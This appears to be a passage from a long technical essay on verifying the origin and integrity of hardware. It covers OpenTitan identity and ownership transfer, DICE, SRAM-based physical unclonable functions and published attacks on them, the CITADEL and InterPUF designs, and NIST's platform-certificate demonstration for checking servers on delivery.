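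In the current version described on the project's wiki, *k* comes from a 256-bit "wafer authentication secret". During wafer test, the test equipment requests this secret from the appliance and passes it to the chip. Someone who copied the secret at that stage could give it to staff at the packaging firm, who could then compute valid tags and obtain genuine certificates for chips that do not exist.

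OpenTitan's specification handles this danger mostly by assuming that the foundry does not collude with the packaging firm, "although some mitigations are considered". That assumption may be reasonable for two unconnected companies in different countries, but it is much less reasonable if one government can pressure both.

### Why altered firmware gets a different key

A measurement is useful only if the customer can rely on whatever reports it. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), an industry standard for small devices, reduces this problem by making the device's key depend on its software. Huber, Hristozov and colleagues (2020), in *The Lazarus Effect*, describe how it works. After each reset, permanent code hashes *M*, the first program on the device that anyone can change, and computes

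*d* = F(*u*, H(*M*))

Here *u* is a secret unique to the device and F is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The permanent code then blocks access to *u* until the next reset and gives *d* to *M*, which derives its signing keys from *d*.

If an interceptor changes one byte of *M*, its hash changes, so *d* changes and the device derives a key pair that does not match the certificate. The interceptor cannot compute the old *d*, because only the permanent code can read *u*. Altered software might go undetected on a computer with a TPM by sending the chip a false hash, but on a DICE device it would need a key that it cannot compute.

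OpenTitan follows the same principle but adds more inputs. In OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the chip computes its root key as

*K* = KDF(*s*, *v* ‖ *q* ‖ *i* ‖ *e* ‖ *g*)

KDF is a one-way key derivation function, and the inputs are:

- *s* and *v*: two secrets from provisioning.
- *q*: the life-cycle state, the debug setting and a hash of the ROM, the permanent start-up code.
- *i*: the device identifier.
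- *e*: a value that represents the ROM extension, the first program that the maker can update.
- *g*: a secret in the circuitry itself.

The chip derives the Creator Identity, the key pair whose public half the maker certifies, from *K*. Since *q* includes the life-cycle state, a chip in the RMA state derives different keys, so the maker cannot reopen a customer's chip and use it to impersonate the customer. The secret *g* does not protect against the foundry, which has the layout and could in principle read *g* from it.

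A legitimate update also changes the software's hash. Huber and colleagues point out that whoever manages the devices can then no longer recognise them by their old identities. Their proposed extension, DICE++, preserves a device's identity and lets the device prove that it installed a particular update.

OpenTitan lets the maker choose what *e* is. If *e* is a hash of the ROM extension, any change to the extension produces a new Creator Identity, which the old certificate no longer matches. If *e* is a tag that stays the same across approved updates, the identity stays the same too. But the tag is only as trustworthy as the signature check on the ROM extension. Someone who stole the maker's signing key could sign a malicious version with the same tag, and the chip would keep its identity.

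The factory program uses a chain of three key pairs. The maker certifies the first, which should stay the same for the life of the chip. The first key signs a certificate for the second, which depends on the hash of the ROM extension. The second key signs a certificate for the third, which depends on the owner's firmware and settings. If the ROM extension changes, the second and third keys change too, but the maker's certificate for the first key stays valid.

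Osorio's *[mask_rom] Add ROM_EXT measurement to the keymgr* added a fuse setting that makes the permanent ROM supply the hash for that second key. With the setting off, the ROM extension has to supply it, and a malicious extension could supply the hash of the genuine version. DICE forbids this kind of arrangement because changeable software must not compute *d*. A buyer should ask the maker how it sets this fuse.

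### What the hospital checks on delivery

Suppose the security chip in the hospital's server is an OpenTitan. The server company is the chip's current owner, and the hospital will be the next one.

Before the server ships, the hospital creates its own keys and sends the public halves to the server company, which then signs a command to unlock the chip. In the newer draft of OpenTitan's transfer protocol, this command can leave the chip open to any new owner or only to one that the current owner names. The hospital should insist on being named, because otherwise whoever opened the crate could claim the chip. When the hospital is named, the chip stores a hash of the hospital's public key and rejects ownership settings from anyone else. Each command also includes a random number that the chip replaces after use, so an interceptor cannot reuse a recorded command.

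When the server arrives, the hospital reads the certificates from the chip, verifies each signature up to the maker's root key and checks the registry for revocations. These checks expose a clone that has only forged certificates, or a chip that the maker has revoked, but not a clone with certificates copied from a genuine chip. A genuine chip keeps its certificates in memory that all its software can read, so they are easy to copy.

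According to the specification, the certificates include an operating mode, which shows whether the chip is in normal use, in debug mode or not fully configured. This would reveal a development part sold as a production chip. The hospital also compares the device identifier with the one the server company sent separately, which catches a swap for another genuine OpenTitan. Finally, it compares the hashes of the ROM and the ROM extension with the maker's reference values to find an altered or outdated version.

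The hospital can now take ownership. The steps in OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* are roughly these:

1. The hospital loads its public keys, with the server company's endorsement, and restarts the chip.
2. The ROM extension verifies the endorsement and erases the code and data of the previous owner.
3. The chip generates a new random owner secret and stores the hospital's keys.
4. The chip starts the hospital's own software and, if its signature is valid, disables the server company's keys and locks the ownership.

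If an interceptor has already claimed the chip, the transfer fails and the hospital learns that something is wrong. If an interceptor has altered the owner's firmware on the chip, the transfer erases the alteration, even if nobody noticed it. The hospital should confirm the erasure, because the newer draft marks one of its erase options as "currently unimplemented".

The new secret gives the chip a new Owner Identity, a second key pair for attestation that the previous owner has never had. The Creator Identity signs the Owner Identity's certificate, which links the hospital's use of the chip to the maker's original statement. The hospital can now send its fresh challenge *n* and have the chip sign it with a key that the Owner Identity certifies. A clone with copied certificates fails this challenge. An unlocked chip may offer only limited attestation, so the full challenge may have to wait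 until the transfer is complete. The owner's software sets the format of the signed report, so the hospital has to make sure that its software includes *n*.

From then on, the hospital can sign the Owner Identity with its own certificate authority and check the chip without contacting the maker. The hospital should still record which of the maker's certificates belongs to which chip, in case the maker revokes one.

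The same procedure works when the hospital sells the server. The maker can endorse a buyer, but it cannot unlock a chip that the hospital still owns. However, an emergency update to the ROM extension may invalidate the Creator Identity and its certificate. OpenTitan's developers acknowledge that, without a shared registry, the buyer then has to trust the certificate provided by the seller, who is one of the parties in the custody record.

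All of this concerns the chip and its firmware, so it would not reveal an extra component on the server's board. It would not reveal a relay either, so the hospital could take ownership of a genuine chip that is in an interceptor's possession.

### What the open design files add

Anyone can read OpenTitan's design down to the code that describes its registers and logic. Reviewers can look for a weak random number generator, a forgotten debug route or a deliberate backdoor, and check that the circuit code implements the life-cycle rules. Google reports that more than 40,000 tests run on the design each night and cover over 90% of its code and functions.

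Publishing the design does not make the chip easier to impersonate. A rival factory could build a working copy from the files, but the copy would have no key certified by the maker. The design alone therefore does not prove a chip's origin. This follows an old principle in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

In *Open-Source Silicon*, a 2026 presentation, Rizzo argues that buyers of proprietary chips have to trust the vendor's claims, whereas with open silicon "you can verify them". Rizzo founded the OpenTitan project and now runs zeroRISC, which sells products based on it. Buyers can verify the open design, but his claim is too strong for the manufactured chip. He notes in his slides that manufacturing a product adds analogue circuits, the physical layout and the foundry's work, none of which a reader of the published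 code can see. An attacker could swap a few standard cells in the layout without changing any published file. Finding such a change requires comparing the silicon with the design.

Laboratory tests help determine whether an attacker can extract the key. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes tests on engineering samples and production chips. The institute's staff exposed the dies by etching and milling. They looked for secrets in side channels, which are physical signals such as power use, and used lasers and electromagnetic pulses to try to cause errors an attacker could exploit. To find the parts worth attacking, they also recorded the faint light that working circuits emit. The work led to several hardening measures.

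This is better evidence than most buyers of a security chip get, particularly because the test tools are public and other laboratories can repeat the experiments. But in its account, the institute does not give success rates or say whether any attack recovered a key. Fraunhofer is also not fully independent, since it worked with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton and has joined the OpenTitan coalition as a testing partner. And it tested samples, so its results don't show whether the chip in the hospital's server is the same.

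Open design files may help buyers most by letting them choose who makes the chip. A buyer who distrusts one factory can order the same design from another, or pay to have its own version made. Rizzo told The Stack that he wants to "decouple the security of your devices from the point of manufacture". That is still an aim, since only one company is producing the first chips. A second manufacturer would give buyers an alternative, but they would still have to trust whichever one signed the certificate.

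### Certificates that may outlive their algorithms

The specification sets a Creator Identity's certificate to expire in the last second of the year 9999, so it effectively has no expiry date. The signature algorithm may become insecure long before then.

OpenTitan's identity keys use ECDSA, a common signature scheme based on elliptic curves. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate an ECDSA secret key from its public key. An attacker with such a computer could calculate a chip's secret key *b* without touching the chip, because anyone can read the public key *B* in the device certificate. An attacker who calculated the maker's secret key could certify any number of fake chips. According to Rizzo's presentation, the US standards agency NIST plans to begin deprecating today's public-key algorithms in 2030 and to disallow them in 2035. A server bought now could still be running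 then.

If nobody can forge the chip's answer in 2026, the hospital's check on delivery remains valid even if a later machine can calculate the chip's key. Later checks are at risk, for example if the hospital sells the server in 2036 and the buyer cannot tell the chip from a forger who has calculated its key.

Google advertises OpenTitan as the first commercially available open-source root of trust with post-quantum secure boot, but the post-quantum protection covers the chip's firmware, not its identity. According to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, the chip holds public keys for both ECDSA and SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme that experts expect to withstand quantum computers. An attacker who broke ECDSA still could not sign malicious firmware under the scheme that combines the two, but could impersonate the chip, because the factory program creates only ECDSA identity keys.

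Post-quantum signatures are also large. OpenTitan's ECDSA signatures take 64 bytes each, while the draft transfer protocol sets aside 8,192 bytes of memory for a signature that includes SLH-DSA. Google plans to use another scheme, ML-DSA, for both secure boot and attestation in a second-generation chip. Rizzo reports that an extended version of OpenTitan's cryptographic processor produces an ML-DSA signature in a median of 6.5 milliseconds, so speed should not be an obstacle. Size may need more work, because the middle-strength version of ML-DSA that he measured has signatures of 3,309 bytes, and the current factory program allows 1,024 bytes for an entire certificate.

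## Identities drawn from a chip's physical variation

An OpenTitan chip stores its root secrets in permanent memory. Bellemare warns in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) that attackers may be able to read some types of permanent memory, such as fuses, by imaging the chip. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output differs from chip to chip because of random manufacturing variation. The chip can rebuild its key from that output each time it starts, so it doesn't have to store the key.

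### Start-up values in memory cells

Many PUFs use static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast working memory in almost every processor. An SRAM cell consists mainly of two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so the cell has two stable states, which represent 0 and 1.

Designers draw the two inverters identically, but no factory can make them exactly alike. When the power comes on, the inverter whose transistor needs less voltage switches first and sets the cell's value. Odom (2025), in *Leveraging SRAM for Counterfeit Detection and Secure 3DIC Integration*, reports that the same inverter reliably switches first in about 80% of cells. In the rest, the two inverters are so similar that electrical noise can determine the value.

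To enrol a chip, the maker switches it on in a secure place and records its start-up values as a reference. A customer can later switch the chip on again and count the start-up bits that differ from the reference.

Suppose the reference for the hospital's security chip has 256 bits, and the hospital accepts a chip whose bits differ from the reference in at most 64 places. If each of *n* bits differs independently with probability *p*, the expected number of differing bits is *np* and the standard deviation is √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

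| | Genuine chip | Unrelated chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a bit differs | 10% | 50% |
| Expected differing bits | 25.6 | 128 |
| Standard deviation | 4.8 | 8 |
| Distance to the limit of 64 | 8 standard deviations | 8 standard deviations |
| Chance of a wrong result | About 1.5 in a trillion | About 2.5 in ten quadrillion |

The 10% noise figure is conservative. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveyed 37 PUF designs that run on existing hardware. Among those that use SRAM start-up values, the highest noise level in the comparison was 9.6%.

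### When the bits are not independent

The table assumes that each cell's value is independent of the others and that two unrelated chips agree on any given bit half the time. Real memories can violate both assumptions. Odom describes older memories in which the wiring layout makes whole bands of columns tend to start up as 0 or as 1.

Imam, Zafar and Munir (2026), in *DUFT*, tested 32 Cypress memory chips and 28 boards with an STM32F407 microcontroller. Noise was low, at 2.5% for the Cypress chips and 3.7% for the microcontrollers, but two chips of the same type differed in only 41% or 42% of their bits. At 41%, an unrelated chip would differ from the hospital's reference in about 105 bits, 5.2 standard deviations from the limit. The chance of a false match rises to about 1 in 18 million, even if the bits are otherwise independent.

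A deliberate forger could make a chip that matches the reference much better than an unrelated chip would. Imam and colleagues estimate from the Cypress measurements that the min-entropy across the population is 0.41 bits per cell. Min-entropy measures how hard a value is to guess, and a fair coin toss has one bit. At 0.41 bits, someone who has studied other chips of the same type can guess a cell correctly about 75% of the time (2^−0.41). A fake chip programmed with these guesses would differ from the reference in about 63 of 256 bits, so it would pass the hospital's check roughly half the time.

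This estimate may be too pessimistic. The researchers blame a poor sample of chips for their low figures, and *SRAM-Based PUF Reliability Prediction Using Cell-Imbalance Characterization in the State Space Diagram* (2022) found that the main weakness of the memory it tested was unreliable cells, not similarity between chips. Still, the estimate shows why the limit should be based on measurements. With noise of 2.5%, a genuine Cypress chip would differ in only about 6 bits, so the hospital could lower the limit to 30, almost five standard deviations below the forger's average. An early anti-counterfeiting scheme based on SRAM took its settings from a theoretical model, and *Evaluation of a PUF Device Authentication Scheme on a Discrete 0.13um SRAM* later checked them against a real memory chip.

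### From a noisy reading to a stable key

Direct matching requires someone to keep the reference, and anyone who steals it can program a fake chip to reproduce it. Alternatively, the chip can turn its start-up values into a secret key. The maker certifies the matching public key, as in the earlier examples, so nobody needs to keep the reference.

The chip must produce the same key every time, so it cannot hash a noisy reading directly. It needs helper data, extra bits computed at enrolment, to correct later readings.

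For example, three cells might have the values 1, 0, 1. The helper data record whether each neighbouring pair differs, and here both do. A later reading gives 1, 1, 1, in which neither pair differs. If only one cell has flipped, it must be the middle one, since that is the only cell in both pairs. The chip then changes that value back to 0.

The helper data reduce eight possibilities to two, the actual values and 0, 1, 0, which would give the same two answers. The three cells therefore now provide only one secret bit. Practical codes are more efficient, but their helper data also reveal some information. Li and Merchant found that few studies measure how much secrecy remains after correction.

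Imam and colleagues describe a full version of the process:

1. At enrolment, the device switches its memory on repeatedly and marks the cells that always start with the same value.
2. It computes helper data for these stable cells, in blocks of 16,384 cells.
3. It stores the helper data and the positions of the stable cells, then deletes the values themselves.
4. At each later start, it reads the memory, ignores the unstable cells, corrects the rest and hashes the result into a 128-bit key.

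The design assumes that an attacker can read everything stored in step 3. The helper data reduced min-entropy by about 0.04 bits per stable cell on the Cypress chips and about 0.09 bits on the microcontrollers.

The number of errors the code must correct also depends on whether errors are independent. If they were, the variance would be about equal to the mean. Because errors cluster, the measured variance was about five times the mean on the microcontrollers and about twice the mean on the Cypress chips. An average block on the microcontrollers had 9.55 errors, and the researchers allowed for six standard deviations above that, or 53 errors per block. Assuming independence would have given 29, which is less than three measured standard deviations above the mean. A failure in any of the 48 blocks spoils the key. With the larger allowance, the key was correct in all 10,000 trials on the Cypress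 chips and all 1,000 on the microcontroller.

Ageing adds further errors. According to Odom, a cell that holds a 1 for a long time becomes more likely to start at 0, and vice versa. This effect can also expose used chips sold as new. A recycled chip would pass an identity check, because it is the chip that the maker enrolled. Odom compares the share of 1s in different parts of the memory, which becomes less even with use. This comparison needs no record of the chip when new. The method worked on six chips after a week of artificial ageing.

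### Whether probing destroys the identity

Advocates of PUFs often say that opening or probing a chip disturbs the variations and destroys the identity. If so, a valid answer would show that nobody had opened the chip during distribution. Bellemare expects most PUFs to behave this way, but calls it the ideal and acknowledges that attackers have read some PUFs without altering them.

Published attacks on SRAM count strongly against the claim. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) used a focused ion beam, a tool that can cut and rewire microscopic circuits, to make a physical clone that gave the same response as the original. Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013) note in their slides, *Invasive PUF Analysis*, that the memory remained fully functional. *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018) reviews an attack that extracted a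 microcontroller's entire SRAM contents by recording the faint light from its circuits through the back of the chip. The review classes this attack as passive and non-destructive.

Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann (2013) developed a cloning attack that does not require opening the chip. It exploits the way SRAM gradually loses its contents after the power goes off, and they tested it on two SRAM PUFs.

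An attacker may not need laboratory equipment. In the design by Imam and colleagues, 24,576 ordinary memory reads provide everything needed to compute the key, so their security argument does not cover attackers who can make them. Other researchers have used voltage glitches to reopen debug access on the same type of microcontroller, so Imam and colleagues present their version on that board only as a proof of concept.

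Another design creates the chip's identity by applying a high voltage to pairs of transistors until one in each pair breaks down. The damage is permanent, so the reading is very stable, but the damage is also visible under an electron microscope. Bellemare cites work that used one to identify the broken transistors and reconstruct the key with very high accuracy.

The claim that tampering changes a chip's fingerprint is more plausible when the random material surrounds the circuit. *COUNTERFOIL* (Dhanuskodi, Li and Holcomb) mentions PUFs that draw a fingerprint from particles scattered in a protective coating. An attacker would have to get through the coating to probe the circuit from that side. Whether this changes the fingerprint enough to be detected depends on the coating, so a buyer should ask for results of attacks on that product.

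Dhanuskodi and colleagues identify a chip by the surface texture of its plastic package. The maker photographs the texture and signs a record of it, and the customer later photographs the package and compares it with the record. In tests on more than 100 chips, the system could tell apart packages from the same mould, and each check took less than 150 milliseconds. The researchers assume that nobody will move a genuine package onto another chip. A fraudster has no reason to destroy one genuine chip to make one fake, but a state might have a reason, and the researchers exclude state attackers.

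Even a PUF that is destroyed by probing protects only itself, so it would not reveal an extra component on the board. A PUF key also does not show that the rest of the chip follows its design. Bellemare points out that this would require the key to depend on the entire circuit.

### CITADEL: registering a chip at first power-up

CITADEL, a 2025 design from the University of Florida, uses PUFs to identify chips made in factories that the design company does not trust. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* describes it as a small security processor that chip designers can add to a larger chip. Its threat model covers attempts by dishonest fabrication sites, test sites and later users to clone chips, make more than the customer ordered, copy the design or resell discarded parts. It does not cover hardware trojans or deliberately induced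 faults, and defending against those would require additional security modules.

The chip's identity comes from small PUF cells spread through its circuit blocks. The danger at the test site is that someone copies the identity during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit. Registration therefore takes place with the chip physically inside an HSM:

1. The chip starts for the first time and connects through the HSM to the design company's online registry.
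2. It collects a PUF response from each chosen block, combines the responses bit by bit using XOR, and hashes the result into a 256-bit identity.
3. The HSM writes the identity and the life-cycle state onto the chip and supplies a communication key.
4. The chip encrypts its identity with this key and sends it to the registry, which refuses any identity it already holds.
5. If the registry accepts the identity, the chip also registers hashes of the individual responses and the codes that unlock its deliberately scrambled circuits.
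6. The HSM moves the chip to its packaging state.

Refusing duplicates stops a second chip from registering under the same identity, but it doesn't show which of the two is genuine. If a thief registered a counterfeit first, the registry would refuse the real chip. The published steps also set no limit on the number of chips, so a factory could get surplus chips registered by putting them through the HSM, unless the design company counted them.

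The procedure depends on the HSM, which the design treats as trustworthy even though it is in an untrusted building. The paper compares the HSM to a cash machine because someone at the site could destroy it but not corrupt its actions or messages. OpenTitan makes a similar assumption about its provisioning appliance. Trusting the HSM is easier to justify than trusting every employee at the site, but an attacker who did corrupt it could register any chips they liked.

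The evaluation measures how much chip area and power CITADEL uses, but not how well it resists attack. The researchers did not manufacture it, but used design software to estimate its overhead in three larger chip designs. It increased chip area by 10.5% to 17.5% and power use by about 11% to 18%. The paper calls this overhead minimal, but it might matter to a maker of cheap chips. A comparison table lists trojan detection among CITADEL's features, although the version evaluated contains no module for it.

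### Packages with chiplets from several vendors

A modern processor package may contain several chiplets, small dies that different companies can design and make. They sit on an interposer, a layer of wiring that connects them. A certificate for one chiplet does not authenticate the others, and the company that assembles the package usually cannot modify another vendor's chiplet to add a check.

*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) proposes putting the PUF in the interposer. The design needs an interposer whose wiring can be reconfigured after manufacture, and such interposers are still mainly a research technology. The PUF sends signals along two similar routes and records which signal arrives first. Tiny differences in the wiring determine each result, so the results differ from one interposer to another. The interposer repeats the comparisons, discards unreliable ones and hashes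 the remaining results into a value *R*.

During enrolment, each chiplet combines its own identifier *j* and secret *z* with *R* and a fixed label *ℓ*:

*G* = H(*j* ‖ *z* ‖ *R* ‖ *ℓ*)

The interposer stores *G*. At a later check, the chiplet and the interposer jointly recompute *G* with a cryptographic method that hides each side's secret inputs from the other. The interposer accepts the chiplet only if the new value matches the stored one. A substitute chiplet without *j* and *z* fails the check, and a fresh random number in each session prevents replays. The joint computation would take an estimated 5 to 30 microseconds.

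The design can also check the wiring, which the PUFs in CITADEL and SRAM cannot do. The interposer gradually shortens the delay on the losing route until that route wins, and records how much it shortened the delay. A hidden component or detour should make one route stand out from the others. This could reveal an addition inside the package, but the evaluation does not include a tampered route.

Tashdid and colleagues treat the inside of each chiplet as unknown and do not consider chiplets that are malicious by design. They leave full protection against side channels to other work. They also assume that enrolment is trustworthy and that the parties to each check may try to learn each other's secrets but will follow the protocol, which a hostile vendor might not do.

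The results come from circuit synthesis and simulation. In five simulated chips, repeated readings agreed 98.2% of the time, and different chips differed in 46.5% of their bits. The researchers trained logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 8,000 challenges and answers. It predicted new answers no better than chance, but a more powerful model might succeed. They have not built a prototype, so nobody has measured how the races behave in real wiring as it heats up and ages.

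## Checking a whole computer on delivery: the NIST demonstration

A certified key or a PUF identifies only one chip in the server the hospital bought. A genuine processor works equally well on a board where somebody has replaced a memory module or soldered on an extra part. A check that relies only on a TPM's attestation key therefore misses altered or counterfeit hardware, as Dave, Wiseman and Safford pointed out in *SEDAT* (2021).

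The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out to show how a customer could check the parts inside a new laptop or server. Its cybersecurity centre worked with computer makers and the NSA. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes what they built and how they tested it.

### Tying a parts list to a security chip

The demonstration relies on platform certificates. A platform certificate is a signed list of the components in a computer as it left the factory.

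As the cuckoo attack showed, a TPM's own certificate does not identify the computer that the TPM is in. It covers only the endorsement key, a key pair unique to that TPM. Dodson (2019), in *Add Trust to Your Supply Chain*, who worked on supply-chain security at Intel, describes how the computer's manufacturer fills the gap by mounting the TPM on the board and signing a second certificate. In simplified form,

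*P* = Sign(*o*, *E* ‖ *L*)

Here *o* is the computer manufacturer's secret key, *E* identifies the TPM's certificate and *L* is the list of components.

The platform certificate has no key of its own, so the customer has to check that the computer contains the TPM identified by *E*. Endorsement keys normally decrypt messages rather than sign them, so the customer's server can encrypt a random secret with the TPM's public key. Only the TPM with the matching secret key can recover it. If an interceptor copies the certificate to a machine with a different TPM, that machine fails the test.

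The rules for the component list come from *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020), a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. A manufacturer that lists a component must give its type, maker and model, but the serial number is optional. The specification classes the list among "properties that are not security related", even though customers use it to look for tampering.

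Parts also change for legitimate reasons. A reseller who adds memory before delivery can sign a delta platform certificate, which lists only the changes and refers to the original certificate. The specification forbids using a delta certificate if somebody has replaced the TPM. Under the current version, published in January 2026, any entity can issue a platform certificate, and the customer decides which issuers to trust, according to the Trusted Computing Group. The hospital should trust as few issuers as possible, because a dishonest reseller could install a malicious card and then sign a certificate that lists it.

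### Equipment and factory records

Dell, HP Inc., Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Intel and Seagate supplied hardware for the NIST project. The NSA contributed open-source checking software, and Archer, Eclypsium and IBM provided tools for tracking and monitoring computers. The team began with Dell, HP and Lenovo laptops, then added servers from Dell, HPE and Intel and three 18-terabyte Seagate drives.

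The project covered three scenarios: making the record at the factory, checking the computer on receipt, and checking it again during use. In the second, an administrator receives a computer through "non-verifiable channels", such as a shop, so the check has to work without a custody record. NIST left out changes to the operating system and any protection that the customer cannot check electronically, so the project did not include inspecting the board by eye.

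In the first phase, the project team had to make its own platform certificates for the Dell and HP laptops. In the second, both companies supplied laptops with certificates already installed. At the factory, Dell's software collected each laptop's component data and created a certificate from it. A hardware security module signed the certificate, and the software stored it in a disk partition that the customer can read.

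Dell's server uses its baseboard management controller as well as a TPM. The controller creates a key pair and signs a certificate request. Dell's certificate authority then certifies the public key together with the component list. Since only that controller could have signed the request, the certificate is also evidence that Dell had that hardware during assembly.

### Checks on receipt and in use

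The procedure varied by manufacturer, but for most of the machines it went roughly as follows:

1. The administrator connects the computer to an isolated network and starts it from a clean operating system supplied over that network.
2. A checking tool retrieves the platform certificate and verifies its signature up to the manufacturer's root key.
3. The tool checks that the certificate belongs to this machine's TPM or management controller.
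4. The tool scans the machine's components and compares them with the certified list.
5. Eclypsium's scanner examines the firmware.
6. The administrator enters the machine and its components in the organisation's inventory.

Dell's server tool sends the controller a cryptographic challenge before it checks any components. If the controller cannot prove that it holds the secret key, the tool reports a failure and does not compare the components with the factory record. Otherwise, it lists any components that differ from that record. The tool works offline, so a customer can check a server before connecting it to a network.

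Checking takes little time. Prowess' *What Is the Best Supply-Chain Solution to Verify Server Configurations?*, a comparison published on Dell's website, timed Dell's tool at 31 seconds per server and HPE's at 659 seconds, or about 11 minutes.

Dell also offers a version that keeps the certificate in its cloud. Customers who buy that version cannot check the certificate locally with the NSA's tool, according to Dell's Chinese-language support page *如何验证安全组件验证(在设备上)证书*.

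Once the laptops were in use, management software repeated the component scan and alerted administrators to any differences from the record. An ordinary repair also causes a difference, so somebody has to update the record after each one. For the laptops checked with the NSA's tool, the team did this by issuing delta certificates. For a Dell server, Dell's technicians update the component list and Dell signs it again.

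### Intel Transparent Supply Chain

Intel sells this kind of check as Intel Transparent Supply Chain. At the factory, the computer's manufacturer runs an Intel program that produces two files. One contains the data for the platform certificate, including details of the TPM and its stored measurements. The other, the Direct Platform Data file, lists the components' part, batch, serial and lot numbers and their origins. The manufacturer uploads both files to Intel for processing and signing, and the customer later downloads them from a website by entering the computer's serial number.

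Intel lists the processor, storage, memory and add-in cards among the components in the data file. The tool that the customer runs covers more. As Diamond and colleagues describe it, the tool reads:

- the motherboard, chassis and processor
- the memory modules and internal drives
- the batteries and power supplies
- the internal keyboard, pointing device and network devices
- the start-up firmware and the version of Intel's remote-management firmware

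Neither list mentions small soldered parts such as voltage regulators or connectors.

The tool compares these readings with the factory file and checks that the serial number of the TPM's endorsement key matches the one in the platform certificate. NIST's account of this step does not mention a challenge to the TPM. A matching serial number would not show that the TPM holds the secret key, so a buyer should ask Intel whether the tool also checks this.

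Lenovo builds its own supply-chain service on Intel's, and Meta uses it to check employees' devices. Intel's website quotes a Meta security engineer saying it "negates a wide range of attacks". This shows that a large buyer finds the service useful, but Intel doesn't say how many altered machines the service has detected.

### What NIST tested

The project team tested the component checks by simulating swapped parts. For the Intel system, the team gave the tool a different computer's data file, and then the wrong platform certificate. Both checks failed, as they should, and the management software reported the failures. For the NSA's tool, the team enrolled a virtual machine and then changed its virtual hardware, and the software detected the change. The guide does not report any test in which a component was physically replaced.

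The tests show that the software detects when two lists differ. They were not designed to determine whether an attacker could make the lists match. Diamond and colleagues state that their analysis was neither a comprehensive test nor a red-team exercise, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. They give no rates for false alarms or missed tampering. They also warn that some of the software was only a proof of concept, and the NSA described its own tool as unsuitable for production use.

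One physical test did involve opening a machine, an HP laptop with a sensor that detects when somebody removes the cover. The laptop was disabled until an administrator unlocked it.

### A swapped memory module

Suppose an interceptor replaces one of the memory modules in the hospital's server. A memory module stores its maker, model and serial number in a small chip, which the server's firmware reads at start-up. If the new module's model or serial number differs from the one on the certified list, the scan reports a mismatch. This would detect the replacement if a thief took expensive memory and left something cheaper, or if a repairer fitted used parts.

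A more careful interceptor can program the original module's details into the replacement. Anyone with the original module can read these details. The platform certificate may also list them, and the demonstration's laptops stored it in an unprotected disk partition.

The hospital cannot detect the replacement with a fresh challenge, because an ordinary memory module has no secret key with which to sign an answer. The module reports the same serial number every time, so anyone who has read the number once can copy it. If the manufacturer left serial numbers out of the certificate, as the specification allows, the interceptor does not need to copy one, because any module of the same make and model will pass.

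### Altered firmware

A computer with a TPM starts through a chain of programs. The first program hashes the second before running it, the second hashes the third, and so on. Dave and colleagues describe the steps as load, measure, extend and execute. To extend a register in the TPM, the chip combines the register's current value *x* with the new measurement *m*:

*x*′ = H(*x* ‖ *m*)

The final value depends on every measurement and their order. Software cannot remove an earlier measurement or set the register to a value of its choice. If an interceptor alters any program after the first, the final value changes.

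The hospital can recognise the change only if it has a trustworthy reference value. The platform certificates in the demonstration listed components but did not include signed firmware hashes. NIST left signed reference values for firmware to later work because they depend on manufacturers publishing them. Intel's factory file includes the TPM's register values, and the customer's tool reads the registers again, but the guide describes comparing only the component data.

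Eclypsium's scanner therefore did much of the firmware checking. It builds a profile of each machine during its first scan and reports later changes, so firmware altered in transit would already be in the profile. The scanner can also flag unexpected or outdated versions on receipt, so it might still catch the alteration, but the guide describes no test with malicious firmware. HP's laptops also have a separate controller that detects corrupted firmware and restores a copy certified by HP.

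The first program is the weakest point, because nothing measures it before it runs. If an interceptor can alter it, the altered program can send the TPM the hashes that the hospital expects. Altered firmware could also hide a swapped part, because scanning tools get some of their component data from the firmware. For example, it could report the original memory module's serial number when a different module is in the slot. A clean operating system does not prevent this, since it gets that data from the same firmware.

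### An added component that reports nothing

A computer finds out what is connected to it by sending a request along a shared set of wires called a bus, and each device replies with its identity. Engineers call this enumeration. The draft standard *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (Trusted Computing Group, 2026) acknowledges that a component stays hidden if it does not respond, and that the bus controller usually cannot guarantee that the replies it receives are accurate.

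An implant that only reads signals on a wire doesn't have to respond to the scan. The hospital's server still has all its original parts, so the scan matches the factory list exactly. The server passes every electronic check in the NIST procedure except the cover sensor, which only some machines have.

A cover sensor could at least show that somebody opened the case. HP can activate its sensor at the factory, so the customer can check the record on delivery. But the sensor gives the same warning whether a reseller added memory or a spy added an implant, and the hospital would have to inspect the board to find out which.

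### Should every component attest for itself?

These gaps strengthen a general objection to proofs of origin, which is that they certify the processor but implants rarely target it. The public cases support this objection to some extent. The chip in Bloomberg's disputed story was supposedly connected to the management controller, and Hezbollah's pagers had explosive in their batteries.

Individual components can have their own keys, so that each can prove its origin and report its firmware. Seagate's drives did this in the NIST demonstration. Each drive stored a certificate that Seagate had signed at the factory. The checking tool verified the certificate, sent the drive a challenge and verified the signed answer. A counterfeit drive with a copied serial number would fail this check because it lacks the secret key.

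The tool used a timestamp as its challenge, which is easier to predict than a random number. If a drive signs any timestamp it receives, an interceptor could collect its answers for the expected delivery date and have a fake drive replay them. A separate check of the drive's firmware used 16 random bytes, which avoids this problem. The project team received the correct firmware hashes directly and built them into the tool, but an ordinary customer would need Seagate to publish them.

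Seagate's drives needed their own software. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF, gives different kinds of components a common way to do the same job. The management controller, for example, could check a network card as follows:

1. The controller and the card agree on a protocol version and cryptographic algorithms.
2. The card sends its certificate, which the controller verifies.
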